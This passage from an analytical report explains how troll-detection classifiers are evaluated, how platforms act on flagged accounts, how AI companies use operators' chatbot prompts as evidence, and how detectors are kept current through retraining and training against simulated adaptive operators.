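Tian and Rizoiu also measured how much it helps to train on several campaigns. When they trained their own detector on twelve campaigns instead of one, its score on an unseen operator rose from 0.43 to 0.62, while its score on familiar campaigns went from 0.91 to 0.90. The benefit therefore did not show up in tests on familiar campaigns, the kind most papers report. Training against simulated operators that try to evade detection raised the score on an unseen operator further, to 0.81.

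### Choosing which groups to test first

A team that monitors many groups of accounts can't run a full test on each one immediately. Tian and Rizoiu suggest measuring how differently two groups behave and starting with the groups least like those in the training data. The calculation needs the accounts' posting histories, but no troll labels:

1. For each group, train a model to predict what an account will do next. It predicts the emotion of the next post, whether the post is a retweet, and how long the account will wait before posting.
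2. Give both groups' models the same set of real account histories.
3. Measure how much the predictions differ at each point, and average the results.

The behavioral distance is a sum of three parts:

Distance = difference in emotion + difference in post type + difference in timing

The parts for emotion and post type use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The part for timing uses a scale where one unit is a tenfold change, such as from one minute to ten.

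Suppose the probability of a retweet is 20% in one model and 60% in the other, which makes the difference in post type 0.12. If the second group also waits twice as long between posts, the difference in timing is 0.30. Adding a difference in emotion of 0.05 gives a distance of 0.47. Timing can easily make up most of the total. Waits range from ten seconds to a day, so the timing difference can reach almost 4, while each of the other differences can't exceed 1.

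The researchers compared this distance with how well detectors carried over in 18 pairings of a training group and a test group. The rank correlation was −0.58, where −1 would mean that a larger distance always went with a lower score and 0 would mean no relationship. The distance therefore helps predict how well a detector will carry over, but the prediction is often wrong. The evidence is also weaker than 18 independent pairings would provide, because the same groups appear in several of them.

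The distance measure worked for Chinese accounts, though not perfectly. Their distance from the Internet Research Agency's accounts was 0.69, compared with a median of 0.62 for all pairings, and a detector trained on the agency's accounts had an F1 of only 0.55 on them. They were even further from the accounts of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, at 0.95, but a detector trained on the GRU's accounts did slightly better on them, with an F1 of 0.59.

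The GRU is the more worrying case. Its accounts were the closest to the Internet Research Agency's, at a distance of 0.42, and a detector trained on the agency worked better on them than on any other group, with an F1 of 0.72. But the detector trained on twelve campaigns missed 58% of the GRU's accounts when its cutoff was set to flag 10% of ordinary accounts. A team that skipped testing on the GRU because its distance was small would have overlooked the campaign where the detector did worst. The GRU's accounts mostly posted by hand through Twitter's website, retweeted little, and wrote original reports about places such as Idlib in Syria.

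A large distance is therefore a good reason to test a group early, but it isn't safe to leave out a group just because its distance is small. The measure also can't find an unknown operation, because someone must first decide which accounts form a group. It is most useful when a platform releases several new campaigns at once, or when an investigator has a suspicious cluster and wants to know whether to trust the existing detector's result for it.

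### A checklist for reading an accuracy claim

1. How did the researchers divide the data? If they did it at random, the score applies to finding more accounts from a campaign that is already partly known.
2. Who ran the campaign in the test? A "new" campaign may come from an operator whose other accounts were in the training data.
3. How far ahead did the detector have to look, and would anyone have had the training labels at that time?
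4. Who were the ordinary users? Look for people who discussed the same subjects in the same months, and for separate false positive rates for groups such as activists and politicians.
5. Did the data on trolls and ordinary users come from the same source, in the same form and over similar periods?
6. Is the number recall, accuracy, F1 or macro-F1? Recall without a false positive rate says almost nothing.
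7. What share of the test cases were trolls? Precision and F1 from a test in which half the accounts are trolls will be much lower on a real platform.
8. How many trolls were in the test? Tian and Rizoiu report a recall of 76% on one archive from the Internet Research Agency, but it contains five accounts, so each one counts for 20 points.
9. Had the detector trained on any of the test accounts? The same detector caught 90% of the agency's accounts in the 2018 archive, which was one of its twelve training campaigns.
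10. Is the score an average or the best of several? Phrases such as "up to 94%" call for a look at the other results, especially the worst one.
11. When did the researchers choose the settings and the cutoff? If they tried several and kept whichever did best in the test, they need a fresh test on data they have not used.

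## Deciding what to do with a flagged account

Even a carefully tested detector can only identify suspects. Because trolls are rare, most of the accounts it flags may belong to genuine users. A platform therefore has to decide which accounts to examine more closely and how much evidence it needs before acting.

### Why most flagged accounts may be genuine

Saeed and colleagues reported a recall of 94% on unseen campaigns and a false positive rate of 1.75% on random Twitter users (11 of 629 wrongly flagged). On a platform with one million accounts, 1,000 of them trolls, a detector with those rates would flag 940 trolls and about 17,480 ordinary users. Its precision would be about 5%, so about 19 of every 20 flagged accounts would belong to ordinary users.

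To reach 50% precision with the same recall, the detector could wrongly flag at most 940 of the 999,000 ordinary accounts. That is a false positive rate of 0.094%, about one nineteenth of the published rate.

| False positive rate | Trolls flagged | Ordinary people flagged | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.75% | 940 | 17,480 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 940 | 4,995 | 16% |
| 0.094% | 940 | 940 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 940 | 100 | 90% |

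The lower rows are optimistic, because a stricter cutoff that spares ordinary people usually misses more trolls too.

A test on 629 people is also far too small to show that a detector is accurate enough. For most of the campaigns that Saeed and colleagues trained their detector on, it flagged none of the ordinary users. But when a test finds no errors in n cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at the 95% confidence level. For 629 people that is 0.48%, which would mean nearly 4,800 people wrongly flagged on this platform. Ruling out a rate above 0.094% would require testing about 3,200 ordinary accounts without an error.

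The true error rate could be higher than the 1.75% that Saeed and colleagues describe as an upper bound. They call it that because it was their worst result for any training campaign, but eleven errors in 629 are compatible with a rate from about 0.9% to 3.1%. The rate could be higher still among people who argue about politics.

### Where to set the cutoff

Staff time limits how many flagged accounts a team can review. At ten minutes each, the 18,420 flagged accounts would take about 3,070 hours, or nearly eight weeks for ten people working full time. A team with less time can start with the highest-scoring accounts and stop when reviews rarely find trolls.

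The team should also review some accounts below the cutoff, or it won't learn what the detector misses. Accounts just below the cutoff are a better choice than a random sample. Only 60 trolls remain among more than 980,000 unflagged accounts, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none.

The other consideration is the harm that each kind of error does. Acting on an account is worthwhile when:

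Probability that it is a troll > H ÷ (H + B)

H is the harm of acting against a genuine user, and B is the benefit of acting against a troll. If removing a genuine user does 20 times as much harm as removing a troll does good, removal is justified only when the probability that the account is a troll exceeds 20 ÷ 21, or about 95%. A review does a genuine user much less harm. If finding one troll is worth 20 wasted reviews, a review is justified above 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. The list in the example is therefore barely good enough for review and far from good enough for automatic removal.

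These weights are value judgments, and they depend partly on how far an operation reaches. OpenAI rates reach on the Breakout Scale. It put the second Chinese operation it exposed in June 2026 in Category One, which means the operation was on one platform and showed no sign of spreading beyond it. It put Russia's Dark Clark in Category Five, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Wide reach is a good reason to investigate sooner, but it doesn't make any particular account more likely to be a troll.

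A detector's raw score can't simply replace the probability in the formula, because researchers often train detectors on equal numbers of trolls and ordinary users, as Saeed and colleagues did. Suppose such a detector gives an account a 90% chance of being a troll, and that the score is reliable for a balanced group. The odds are then 9 to 1. On a platform with 999 ordinary users for every troll, the odds are 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. A team that removed every account scoring above 90% would remove mostly genuine people, even though the threshold seems cautious.

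### Matching the response to the evidence

A platform has milder options than removal. The scale below is a reasonable way to order them, though nobody has tested it as a decision rule.

| Response | Evidence needed | Harm to a genuine user |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the account | A high score from the detector | Small, unless staff examine private records |
| Limit its reach | A reviewer has found signs of a false identity or covert coordination | Smaller audience, perhaps without the user knowing |
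| Remove it | Independent evidence that the account is fake or that an operator controls it | Loss of the account, its contacts and its history |
| Label it as state-linked | Evidence of who runs it | A public accusation of working for a foreign government |

Labeling an account as linked to a particular state requires more evidence than removing it, even though a label might seem gentler. To remove an account, a platform only has to show that the account broke a rule. X, for example, suspends accounts that violate its authenticity policy, and it can establish that an identity is false without knowing who invented it. To name a state, the platform must also show that the state is behind the account, which the detectors described so far can't do.

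Limiting an account's reach seems suitable for uncertain cases because staff can easily reverse it. But people who don't know that a platform has restricted them can't appeal, so a mistake may last for months. A time limit on each restriction would reduce that risk.

Some real people who have become involved with a covert operation need a different response. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), its report on the International Burke Institute, found signs that a few real individuals in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions. OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. In such a case, a platform can act against the institute's accounts and links but leave the individuals alone.

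### People wrongly called trolls

Platforms and researchers have both wrongly accused real people of being trolls or bots. Reddit did so in its 2018 list of Russian accounts, and so did studies that relied on the bot detector Botometer.

The 116 accounts that Saeed and colleagues flagged outside their test data may include more such mistakes. The detector flagged them from among 2,696 accounts that had used an imitation Twitter app. If it wrongly flagged 1.75% of ordinary users here too, about 47 of the 116 would belong to ordinary users.

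The words that distinguish the flagged accounts are another reason for doubt. They include "igualdad" (Spanish for equality), "8m", a common Spanish abbreviation for International Women's Day (March 8), and "admtvosenlucha", roughly "administrative staff in struggle". Genuine campaigners for women's rights or better pay would use the same words. The list also includes two Arabic words for God. Saeed and colleagues read these as a possible sign that trolls were exploiting religious feeling, but millions of sincere believers write them every day.

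Saeed and colleagues acknowledge that they have no definite proof that the 116 accounts their detector flagged are trolls. In their case studies, some of these accounts shared the same political retweets and stock advice as known trolls. This is weak confirmation, because the detector selected accounts for behaving like known trolls, and ordinary users can also share a popular post.

They recommend combining the detector with human analysts, but reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the 940 flagged trolls and wrongly confirm 2% of the 17,480 ordinary people. The platform would remove 846 trolls and about 350 genuine users, so nearly three in ten removals would be wrong. Reviewers may also lean toward agreeing with the detector. Mixing some unflagged accounts into their queue, without telling them which, would show how often they do.

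### Evidence from outside the classifier

Evidence that the classifier did not use is the most useful for confirming a flag. Suppose half of the 940 flagged trolls have logged in from a device that also ran known troll accounts, but only one in 1,000 of the wrongly flagged people has. Keeping only the accounts with such a login would leave 470 trolls and about 17 genuine people, a precision of 96%.

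The improvement would be much smaller if the two kinds of evidence overlapped. If the detector already used posting hours, a reviewer would learn little from noticing that an account posted during the Moscow working day, because many of the people it wrongly flagged would also post during those hours.

Login and device records are the strongest evidence most platforms have, but a shared device may belong to a family or a library. The records don't always show who directs a network, either.

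Payment records can link a flagged account to a name or a bank. The Chinese contractor that OpenAI exposed in June 2026, for example, planned to combine ordinary posts with Facebook advertising, which requires payment. But the records may lead only to an intermediary, and many trolls never buy anything.

Investigators can test an organisation's story against its domain records and the content of its website. The Burke Institute claimed to have experts such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky, but its website was registered only in February 2025. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere. One attributed research on migration to an Australian professor of food science. Another called Germany's three-party "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using the word for traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic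 languages.

New websites and clumsy translations are common, so neither would prove much alone. Together with the copied articles and false credits, they make a strong case that the institute was deceptive. The evidence that operators in Russia were promoting it came from their use of ChatGPT.

Tips can tell a platform where to start, as the FBI's did in the Peace Data case.

### What AI companies see when operators use their models

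An AI company may see the instructions behind a post, which can be direct evidence of intent that the public post seldom provides. The Burke Institute's promoters told ChatGPT in Russian to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. One user in the second Chinese operation called the accounts it ran a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform, and asked for content that would benefit China.

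Operators also use chatbots for office work. Bot Mutiny reports that Dark Clark's operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and that OpenAI mostly did not see them use it to create campaign content. The reports gave details about campaigns that had not previously been attributed to Russia, according to NPR. A program built to detect AI-written posts would have missed most of this operation. But staff have a reason to exaggerate to their boss, so investigators have to check claims of success in these reports against what appeared in public.

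Similar evidence exists for other companies' models. DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns.

An AI company's investigation can also include accounts whose posts did not come from its models. In the second Chinese case, OpenAI linked the group behind the false story about stolen ChatGPT data to X accounts that had posted ChatGPT's text, partly because both had quoted the same tweet.

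X appeared to have independently suspended all the accounts that quoted this tweet. Two companies reaching the same conclusion from different data is much better evidence than one company copying another's list, as Twitter may have done with Reddit's. But X may have suspended the accounts as ordinary spam, so its decision supports the finding that they were fake but not the link to China.

Companies can also connect cases by reading each other's reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) explains that a public report by Anthropic allowed OpenAI to link an operation on Anthropic's model to an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before. The actor had moved from one company's model to the other's, so each company had seen only part of its work. In an earlier case, described in KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*, Meta banned the Israeli firm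 Stoic and sent it a cease-and-desist letter, while OpenAI traced the operation's AI-generated comments to Instagram, Facebook and X.

This evidence has limits too. OpenAI could not identify the institution behind the second Chinese operation, although the users' requests resembled the work of China's public security system. An AI company also cannot see how operators use an open-weight model on their own computers.

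### Removing one account or the whole network

If a platform removes some of an operator's accounts and leaves others, the operator can compare them and guess what gave the removed ones away. The Chinese contractor had studied Facebook extensively, including its recommendation and reporting systems, and discussed in work reports how to keep accounts active by anticipating enforcement.

The main argument for removing a whole network at once is that it gives the operator fewer chances to adapt. If a platform removes 100 accounts in ten batches, the operator has nine chances to adjust the accounts that remain. If it removes all 100 at once, the operator has to rebuild before it can test a new approach. Investigators who wait can also follow the connections between accounts and find members that the detector missed.

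Waiting lets the accounts continue to post and gain followers. A large removal also makes a wrong attribution more serious, because investigators who mistake a group of activists for part of an operation silence the whole group. They therefore need some evidence about each account beyond its connection to the others.

Acting early, as Twitter did against part of the 2019 Chinese spam network, prevents more harm but leaves investigators with few posts to judge. It therefore works best when investigators have other evidence, such as a shared device or thousands of automated registrations.

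Whether a platform should act against flagged accounts immediately or keep watching them depends on what the accounts are doing. It should probably act immediately against accounts that publish false voting instructions the day before an election, even if other members of the network escape. A small network that is still building its personas does less immediate harm, so the platform has more to gain from watching it.

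Publishing the results involves a similar trade-off, because both researchers and operators can read a company's report. OpenAI could connect the two operations only because Anthropic had published its findings. Companies can limit what operators learn by sharing account names and examples while keeping their cutoffs and technical signals private.

### Which channels still worked in 2026

Companies kept finding and removing accounts before the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026. X suspended 13,000 accounts allegedly linked to Iran, China and Russia (Sunil, 2026, *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*). The suspensions show that X was still enforcing its rules, but not how many of the accounts were really trolls. OpenAI gave the authorities information about both Dark Clark and the Iranian operation with invented journalists.

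The federal government did much less than before. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had set up a war room for every federal election since 2018 to exchange intelligence with state and local officials. It had also taught the public about foreign disinformation. This time the agency would be "largely absent", according to a *New York Times* report published the day before the vote and quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

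The cuts to federal election security work went beyond one agency. According to CBS News' *Trump zeroes in on election security*, the government has cut thousands of workers who helped keep elections secure since President Trump began his second term. Sources cited in DiMolfetta's *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (2026) describe weakening cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which worked on foreign propaganda, no longer exists.

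Universities also lost capacity for outside checking. DiResta writes that the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of removals and influence operations between 2019 and 2024, covering governments, political parties and PR firms. Some outside checking continues, such as the work on X's August announcement, but the Clemson researcher who did it had to reconstruct activity that a platform might once have shared.

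A platform can still confirm a flag with its own login records, and AI companies can still share what they see. But local officials who notice a false story now have more trouble getting help from federal intelligence, and independent researchers have more trouble finding out whether a platform removed the right people. Nobody has measured how many trolls escape detection as a result.

### The dispute over censorship

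Critics of this work argue that the government used researchers as intermediaries to get platforms to suppress speech. In 2026 Sarah Rogers, the under secretary of state for public diplomacy, released documents from the Global Engagement Center. DiResta quotes the claim that these documents showed the center was "heavily involved" in "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election.

A company that the government regulates may treat even a polite tip as pressure to remove a post, even if officials never order it to. Critics also have reason to worry because trolls are rare, so a system that acted on every flag would silence far more citizens than foreign agents.

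DiResta helped run the Election Integrity Partnership, the research project that Rogers accused of serving as the proxy, and so has a personal stake in the answer. DiResta says the center sent the partnership 15 tips relevant to its election work, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media, and that none asked for censorship. The researchers analyzed the tips and thought only nine were worth raising with a platform. The platforms made their own decisions and ignored some of what the partnership sent.

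DiResta also points out that Stanford's researchers investigated covert operations by contractors linked to the Pentagon, which makes it hard to believe that they simply served the government. When X announced in August 2026 that it had removed Chinese accounts, Rogers praised this as a shift toward "counterspeech and exposure". DiResta replies that Twitter and Stanford used to do exactly this.

The documents provide little support for the claim of large-scale censorship through this channel. Fifteen tips is a small number, and platforms ignored some of the partnership's messages, which suggests that they felt free to refuse. But the figures cover one government center and one research project, so they can't show how other agencies dealt with the platforms.

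Critics distrust any government role in pointing out speech to a platform, while researchers defend sharing evidence as long as the platform decides for itself. A public record of each tip, the evidence behind it, the platform's decision and the result of any appeal would let outsiders check whether the platform did decide for itself. It would also show how often people who were flagged turned out to be genuine, a count that most detectors lack.

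## Keeping the detector current as operators change

A detector needs maintenance after a platform starts using it, and a drop in its accuracy can be hard to notice. If it flags fewer accounts this month than last, there may be fewer trolls, or the trolls may have become better at hiding.

A troll network that goes quiet may still return. In late January 2026, activity by Doppelganger, the Russian network known for its copies of news sites, suddenly stopped on Meta's platforms for more than a month. According to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), the network came back in March with the same crude advertisements, now aimed at Hungary before its election. By late May it had returned to its usual French and German audiences.

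The organisations behind Doppelganger also launched several smaller campaigns that used different methods. One promoted a party in Armenia's June election with only 25 Facebook accounts, 13 pages and 13 Instagram accounts. A team watching only for Doppelganger's mass of advertisements could easily have missed it.

Other evidence can help explain a fall in flags:

| Possible explanation | What else the team would expect to see |
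|---|---|
| The trolls have stopped or paused | Investigators who don't use the detector also find fewer |
| The trolls are hiding better | Investigators find as many as before, but the detector gives them low scores |
| The trolls have moved | The same links, personas or slogans appear on other platforms |
| The detector's data has changed | Scores shift for ordinary accounts too, often on a single day |

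Checking the flagged accounts more carefully shows what share of them are trolls (precision), but gives no information about the trolls the detector missed.

### Estimating how many trolls the detector misses

To estimate recall, a team needs trolls that somebody found without using the detector, for example through a tip or a criminal investigation. If investigators find 300 trolls this way and the detector had already flagged 60 of them, its recall is about 60 ÷ 300, or 20%.

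Biologists count fish in much the same way, as *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) explains. They mark the fish they catch, release them and later make a second catch. If 40% of the fish in the second catch are marked, they probably marked about 40% of all the fish. The same reasoning gives a rough total for trolls. If the classifier has correctly flagged 100 trolls and its recall is 20%, about 500 trolls were active.

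Chance alone makes the estimate uncertain. If the classifier catches 60 of 300 trolls, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 25%. If it catches 6 of 30, the range is about 10% to 37%. The real uncertainty is often larger because trolls come in groups. If all 300 belong to three campaigns, the team has measured recall on only those three, and recall on a fourth could be quite different.

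The method also depends on assumptions that trolls are likely to violate. *Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap* lists two important ones: the two searches must be independent, and every member of the population must be equally easy to find. But careless trolls are easier for both investigators and classifiers to find, so the two searches tend to catch the same accounts, which makes the classifier look better than it is.

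An invented example shows how large the error can be. Of 1,000 active trolls, 400 are careless and 600 are careful:

| | Careless trolls | Careful trolls | All trolls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Active | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Found by investigators | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Found by both | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The estimate is again 60 ÷ 300, or 20%, but the true recall is 100 ÷ 1,000, or 10%. The estimated total is 500 trolls, half the real number. The classifier has also missed every careful troll, which isn't visible in the overall 20% but would have been if the 300 had been broken down by type of account.

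Epidemiologists have the same problem when they count cases of a disease from hospital records and doctors' reports, since the same doctors may supply both. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because epidemiologists cannot tell from two whether they depend on each other. For trolls, the third source could be an AI company's referrals or a court case. If the classifier had flagged 20% of the trolls that the platform's investigators found but only 5% of those in a court case, the team would know that 20% was too high for some kinds of troll.

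The estimate can also be too low. If the platform suspends flagged accounts at once, investigators who search only active accounts will miss the trolls that the classifier caught. The comparison should therefore include suspended accounts. It should also exclude any troll that investigators found by following up one of the classifier's flags, since counting it would credit the classifier for a discovery it had prompted.

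Meta reports that behavior, technical traces and network analysis still expose influence operations, even though every network in its August report used generative AI in some way. This is good evidence that these signals still work against some operators. But the report covers only networks that Meta caught, so it can't show what share Meta missed.

### Retraining and label delay

When recall falls, the usual remedy is to retrain the classifier on newer troll accounts, but somebody first has to confirm that those accounts are trolls. The time between a troll account's activity and that confirmation, called label delay, limits how much retraining can achieve.

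In this invented example, recall is 90% with brand-new labels and falls by five percentage points for each month of the labels' age. Confirming a label takes three months. If the team retrains the classifier every month, its newest labels age from three months to four before the next retraining. They average 3.5 months old, so recall averages 90 − 5 × 3.5, or 72.5%. If the team retrains every six months, the labels age from three months to nine, and recall averages 60%.

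| Label delay | Average recall, retrained monthly | Average recall, retrained every six months |
|---|---:|---:|
| Three months | 72.5% | 60% |
| One month | 82.5% | 70% |

In general, for this example:

Average recall = 90 − 5 × (label delay + half the time between retrainings)

Cutting the delay in confirming suspects by one month helps as much as shortening the time between retrainings by two months. With a three-month delay, even constant retraining could not raise average recall above 75%. A platform may therefore improve recall more by hiring investigators to confirm suspects faster than by retraining the detector more often.

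In practice, a detector's accuracy probably falls quickly at first as its labels are delayed, then more slowly. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Botos, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect in programs classifying a changing stream of images. On one dataset, accuracy was 20.2% when labels arrived immediately and 11.7% when they arrived 100 steps late. About half of that loss came from the first ten steps of delay, while going from 50 steps to 100 lowered accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points. If troll detectors behave similarly, even a short delay reduces accuracy substantially, and a team whose labels are already years old would gain little from making them slightly newer.

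More computing power recovered only part of the loss. The researchers also tried 12 methods that learned from the newest images before their labels arrived, but with equal computing power, none did better than training on the late labels alone. Training on the old labeled images that most resembled the newest unlabeled ones worked better.

A troll detector could similarly give more weight to old campaigns whose accounts behave like those now active. However, the program first predicts a label for each new example, then retrieves old examples with that label. If it mislabels a new kind of troll as an ordinary user, it will retrieve old examples of ordinary users, which may reinforce the error.

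Newer labels don't always help. Achimescu and Sultanescu tested this on their Romanian newspaper comments, where the labels were accusations from other readers. They trained one classifier on accusations from January to March 2017 and others on later ones, then tested them all on comments from April to October. When the classifiers could use details such as a comment's rating, old labels worked about as well as new ones. With text alone, new labels raised the best F1 score from 0.32 to 0.42.

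The words had apparently changed more than readers' habit of downvoting unpopular comments. The result is based on only a few months of data about accused trolls, not confirmed ones, but it suggests that a text classifier needs retraining sooner than one that uses account details. Whether to keep the old labels is less clear. Adding them to the new ones lowered the text score for one type of classifier from 0.42 to 0.37, but raised it for another from 0.31 to 0.39.

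Older examples are worth keeping because operators can return to old tactics. Doppelganger did so after its break, and a detector trained only on the most recent month's trolls might no longer have recognised those tactics.

### Deciding when to retrain

A team could also wait to retrain its classifier until there is a sign that the data has changed. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) tests this on malware, whose developers also change their work to avoid detection. It compares classifiers that were never retrained, retrained on a schedule, or retrained only when a second program detected drift.

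The best of their drift detectors needs no labels. It learns what typical older data looks like, then counts how many new examples fall outside that range:

Drift ratio = examples outside the range ÷ examples inside it

If 5 of 100 programs fall outside, the ratio of programs outside to programs inside is about 0.05. If 20 of the next 100 do, it rises to 0.25, which might be enough to trigger retraining. Across 400 experiments, classifiers retrained in response to drift were almost as accurate as those retrained on a schedule, with fewer retrainings.

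Such an alarm would be less reliable for trolls. An election changes what everybody talks about, so it could set off the alarm even if the trolls had done nothing new. An operator that imitated ordinary users well might not set it off. The method mainly saves computing time, whereas troll detection is usually limited by a shortage of confirmed labels. Investigators may get the most from the alarm by using it to decide where to look for new labels.

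Some researchers have tried to avoid label delay by working without labels. For *TrollHunter2020*, Jachim, Sharevski and Pieroni (2020) followed Twitter during that year's US presidential debates and election. They argued that a classifier trained on trolls from 2016 would miss false stories about subjects such as COVID-19. For each event they chose about 20 current search terms, such as "fly" after a fly landed on Vice President Mike Pence's head during a debate.

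Their program searched for new tweets every three minutes. It counted how often each of the ten most common nouns appeared with each of the ten most common verbs, then looked for unusually strong pairs. After the final presidential debate, the strongest pair was "build" and "cage", from an argument over which president had built the cages that held immigrants.

The program could follow a new subject within minutes because it did not have to learn which accounts were trolls. For the same reason, it could not tell a troll's post from a sincere one, and many Americans had their own opinions about the cages. Jachim and colleagues reported no accuracy figures. They meant the program as an aid for human analysts, who could examine the topics it suggested but would still have needed a separate way to find the trolls.

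### Training against simulated operators

Retraining fits a detector to what operators have already done. In November 2026, Tian and Rizoiu tried to prepare a detector for changes operators had not yet made by training it against simulated operators that adapt to it.

Their detector reads an account's history one post at a time. After each post it can wait for more evidence, flag the account as a troll or pass it as ordinary. It earns one point for a correct decision, loses one for flagging an ordinary user and loses two for passing a troll. Each wait carries a small penalty, to encourage early decisions. Ignoring that penalty, these rewards make flagging the better choice once the probability that an account is a troll exceeds 40%. That is a reasonable cutoff for sending accounts to a human reviewer but far too low for removing them automatically.

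The opponents are software agents. Most start out trained to imitate the accounts in archived campaigns, and some of these also get extra training. The agents choose the emotion, type and timing of their posts, and a language model writes the text. The researchers reward some agents for reach, some for evading detection and some for both. They measure reach as the number of reactions that another program predicts a post will get.

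The training has three stages:

1. An agent and a detector take turns learning. Each sometimes practises against older versions of the other, so that it doesn't forget how to deal with them. The researchers ran ten of these contests, including one with an agent that never adapted.
2. Every agent then faces every detector. The agents that escape most often count as the hardest.
3. A new detector trains first against the easiest agent. Harder ones join when it can cope with those it already faces, or after a set amount of training.

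Tian and Rizoiu used 20 campaigns from Twitter's archives, 12 for training and eight for testing. The table compares detectors with different training:

| Training | Adaptive agents missed | Ordinary accounts flagged | Macro-F1 on unseen operators |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 archived campaigns only | 43% | 12% | 0.62 |
| One kind of adaptive agent | 29% | 13% | 0.67 |
| Agents from all ten contests, random order | 22% | 11% | 0.74 |
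| Agents from all ten contests, easiest first | 15% | 10% | 0.81 |

The full method missed 65% fewer adaptive agents than the detector trained only on archives, at a similar false positive rate. Training order mattered a great deal. When training started with the hardest agents, the detector scored only 0.67 on unseen operators, perhaps because it caught those agents too rarely at first to learn from its successes.

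The variety of agents seems to have mattered as much as the adversarial training itself. Training against a single kind of agent raised the score on unseen operators from 0.62 to between 0.64 and 0.67, while training against all of them in random order raised it to 0.74. *Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework* (2025) also found that a detector trained on successive versions of a simulated bot did better on unfamiliar data, and attributed better detection mainly to having more examples and more variety among them.

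The 65% figure makes the detector look better than it is, because the detector had trained against the same agents it faced in the test. Tian and Rizoiu therefore ran a harder test, in which they froze each trained detector and then trained new agents to evade it. The full method's worst miss rate was 23%, compared with 81% for the detector trained only on archives. This is better evidence that the detector can withstand an opponent who adapts, at least for a while. The new agents had only 100 rounds of training, and a patient operator might try for longer, but a real operator also loses accounts with each failed attempt and often can't tell what gave them away.

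On real trolls from unseen operators, the detector scored 0.81, well above the 0.62 it scored when trained on archives. But IOHunter, which uses connections between accounts as well as their text, scored 0.79 without any simulated opponents, and the two-point difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. The two approaches could probably be combined, since one uses an account's sequence of actions and the other uses its connections.

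The simulated opponents helped most with operators that had few or no campaigns in the training data. Compared with training only on archives, the full method raised the F1 score by 24 points for the accounts run from Ghana and Nigeria, which Tian and Rizoiu treat as an operator with no training campaigns, and by 13 points for the Internet Research Agency, which had several. It also helped with the GRU's accounts, even though these behave much like the Internet Research Agency's. With the cutoff set to flag 10% of ordinary accounts, the detector found 73% of the GRU's accounts instead of 42%.

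The method also made the detector less dependent on recent labels. When the researchers left out all data from 2020, the full detector's F1 score on trolls from 2021 fell by 7 points, from 0.86 to 0.79, while the score of the detector trained only on archives fell by 19 points. Teams that wait a long time for labels may therefore gain the most from simulated opponents.

Even so, with the error rates in the table, the full detector's precision would be only about 15% if 2% of accounts were trolls.

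The simulation also leaves out much of what real operators do. Its agents can change only three things about their posts, and they can't buy old accounts, open a front organisation, hire local writers or move to another platform, all of which real operators have done. The agents learned from troll archives dating from October 2018 to February 2021, before current AI tools existed. These archives include only campaigns that were at least 60% in English. The results show that the detector can resist changes in how an account posts, which is one of several ways operators adapt.

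### Whether operators must choose between reach and concealment

A detector that doesn't catch every troll can still be useful if avoiding it hinders the operator. In a 2019 Reuters interview carried by The Moscow Times, Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, Nathaniel Gleicher, said that the company's automated systems flag accounts that go viral very quickly, and that operators who hide carefully find it harder to build an audience.

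Tian and Rizoiu's simulations partly support this. Agents trained for engagement took up fast, emotional retweeting, as archived trolls had, so a detector trained on the archives could recognise it. As the agents learned to seek reach alone, the detector's performance against them rose from 0.73 to 0.92.

The individual agents' results are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that seeking reach makes an agent easier to catch. Two of the three agents rewarded only for reach were caught more often than an agent that copied real trolls, by 5 and 11 percentage points. The third, which had trained for engagement before the contest, gained by far the most predicted reactions, about 45 per post, yet was caught slightly less often than the copying agent.

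Among the agents rewarded for evasion, the one first trained for engagement kept most of its advantage after it learned to evade. It had about 19 more predicted reactions per post than the copy, compared with only about three more for the other two agents. Its escape rate was also 25 percentage points higher than the copy's. An operator that already knows how to attract an audience might therefore be able to hide without losing all of that audience.

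In the simulation, agents rewarded for both goals improved less at evading detection than agents rewarded only for evasion, and the difference depended on where an agent started. Two improved by 12 percentage points less, and the third by only three points less. Predicted reactions are a weak substitute for an actual audience, because the program that makes the predictions may be wrong about behavior it has never seen.

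Real operations provide stronger evidence that avoiding detection can limit an operation's influence. Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that ran from 2014 into 2020, produced at least 2,500 pieces of content in seven languages on more than 300 platforms, according to *Exposing Secondary Infektion* by Nimmo, François and colleagues. It often used an account for one post and then abandoned it. This made the network harder to track but kept its accounts from building an audience, iNFOnews reported. EUvsDisinfo quotes the investigators' finding that very few of the operation's stories had any impact, judged by how outside users engaged with them.

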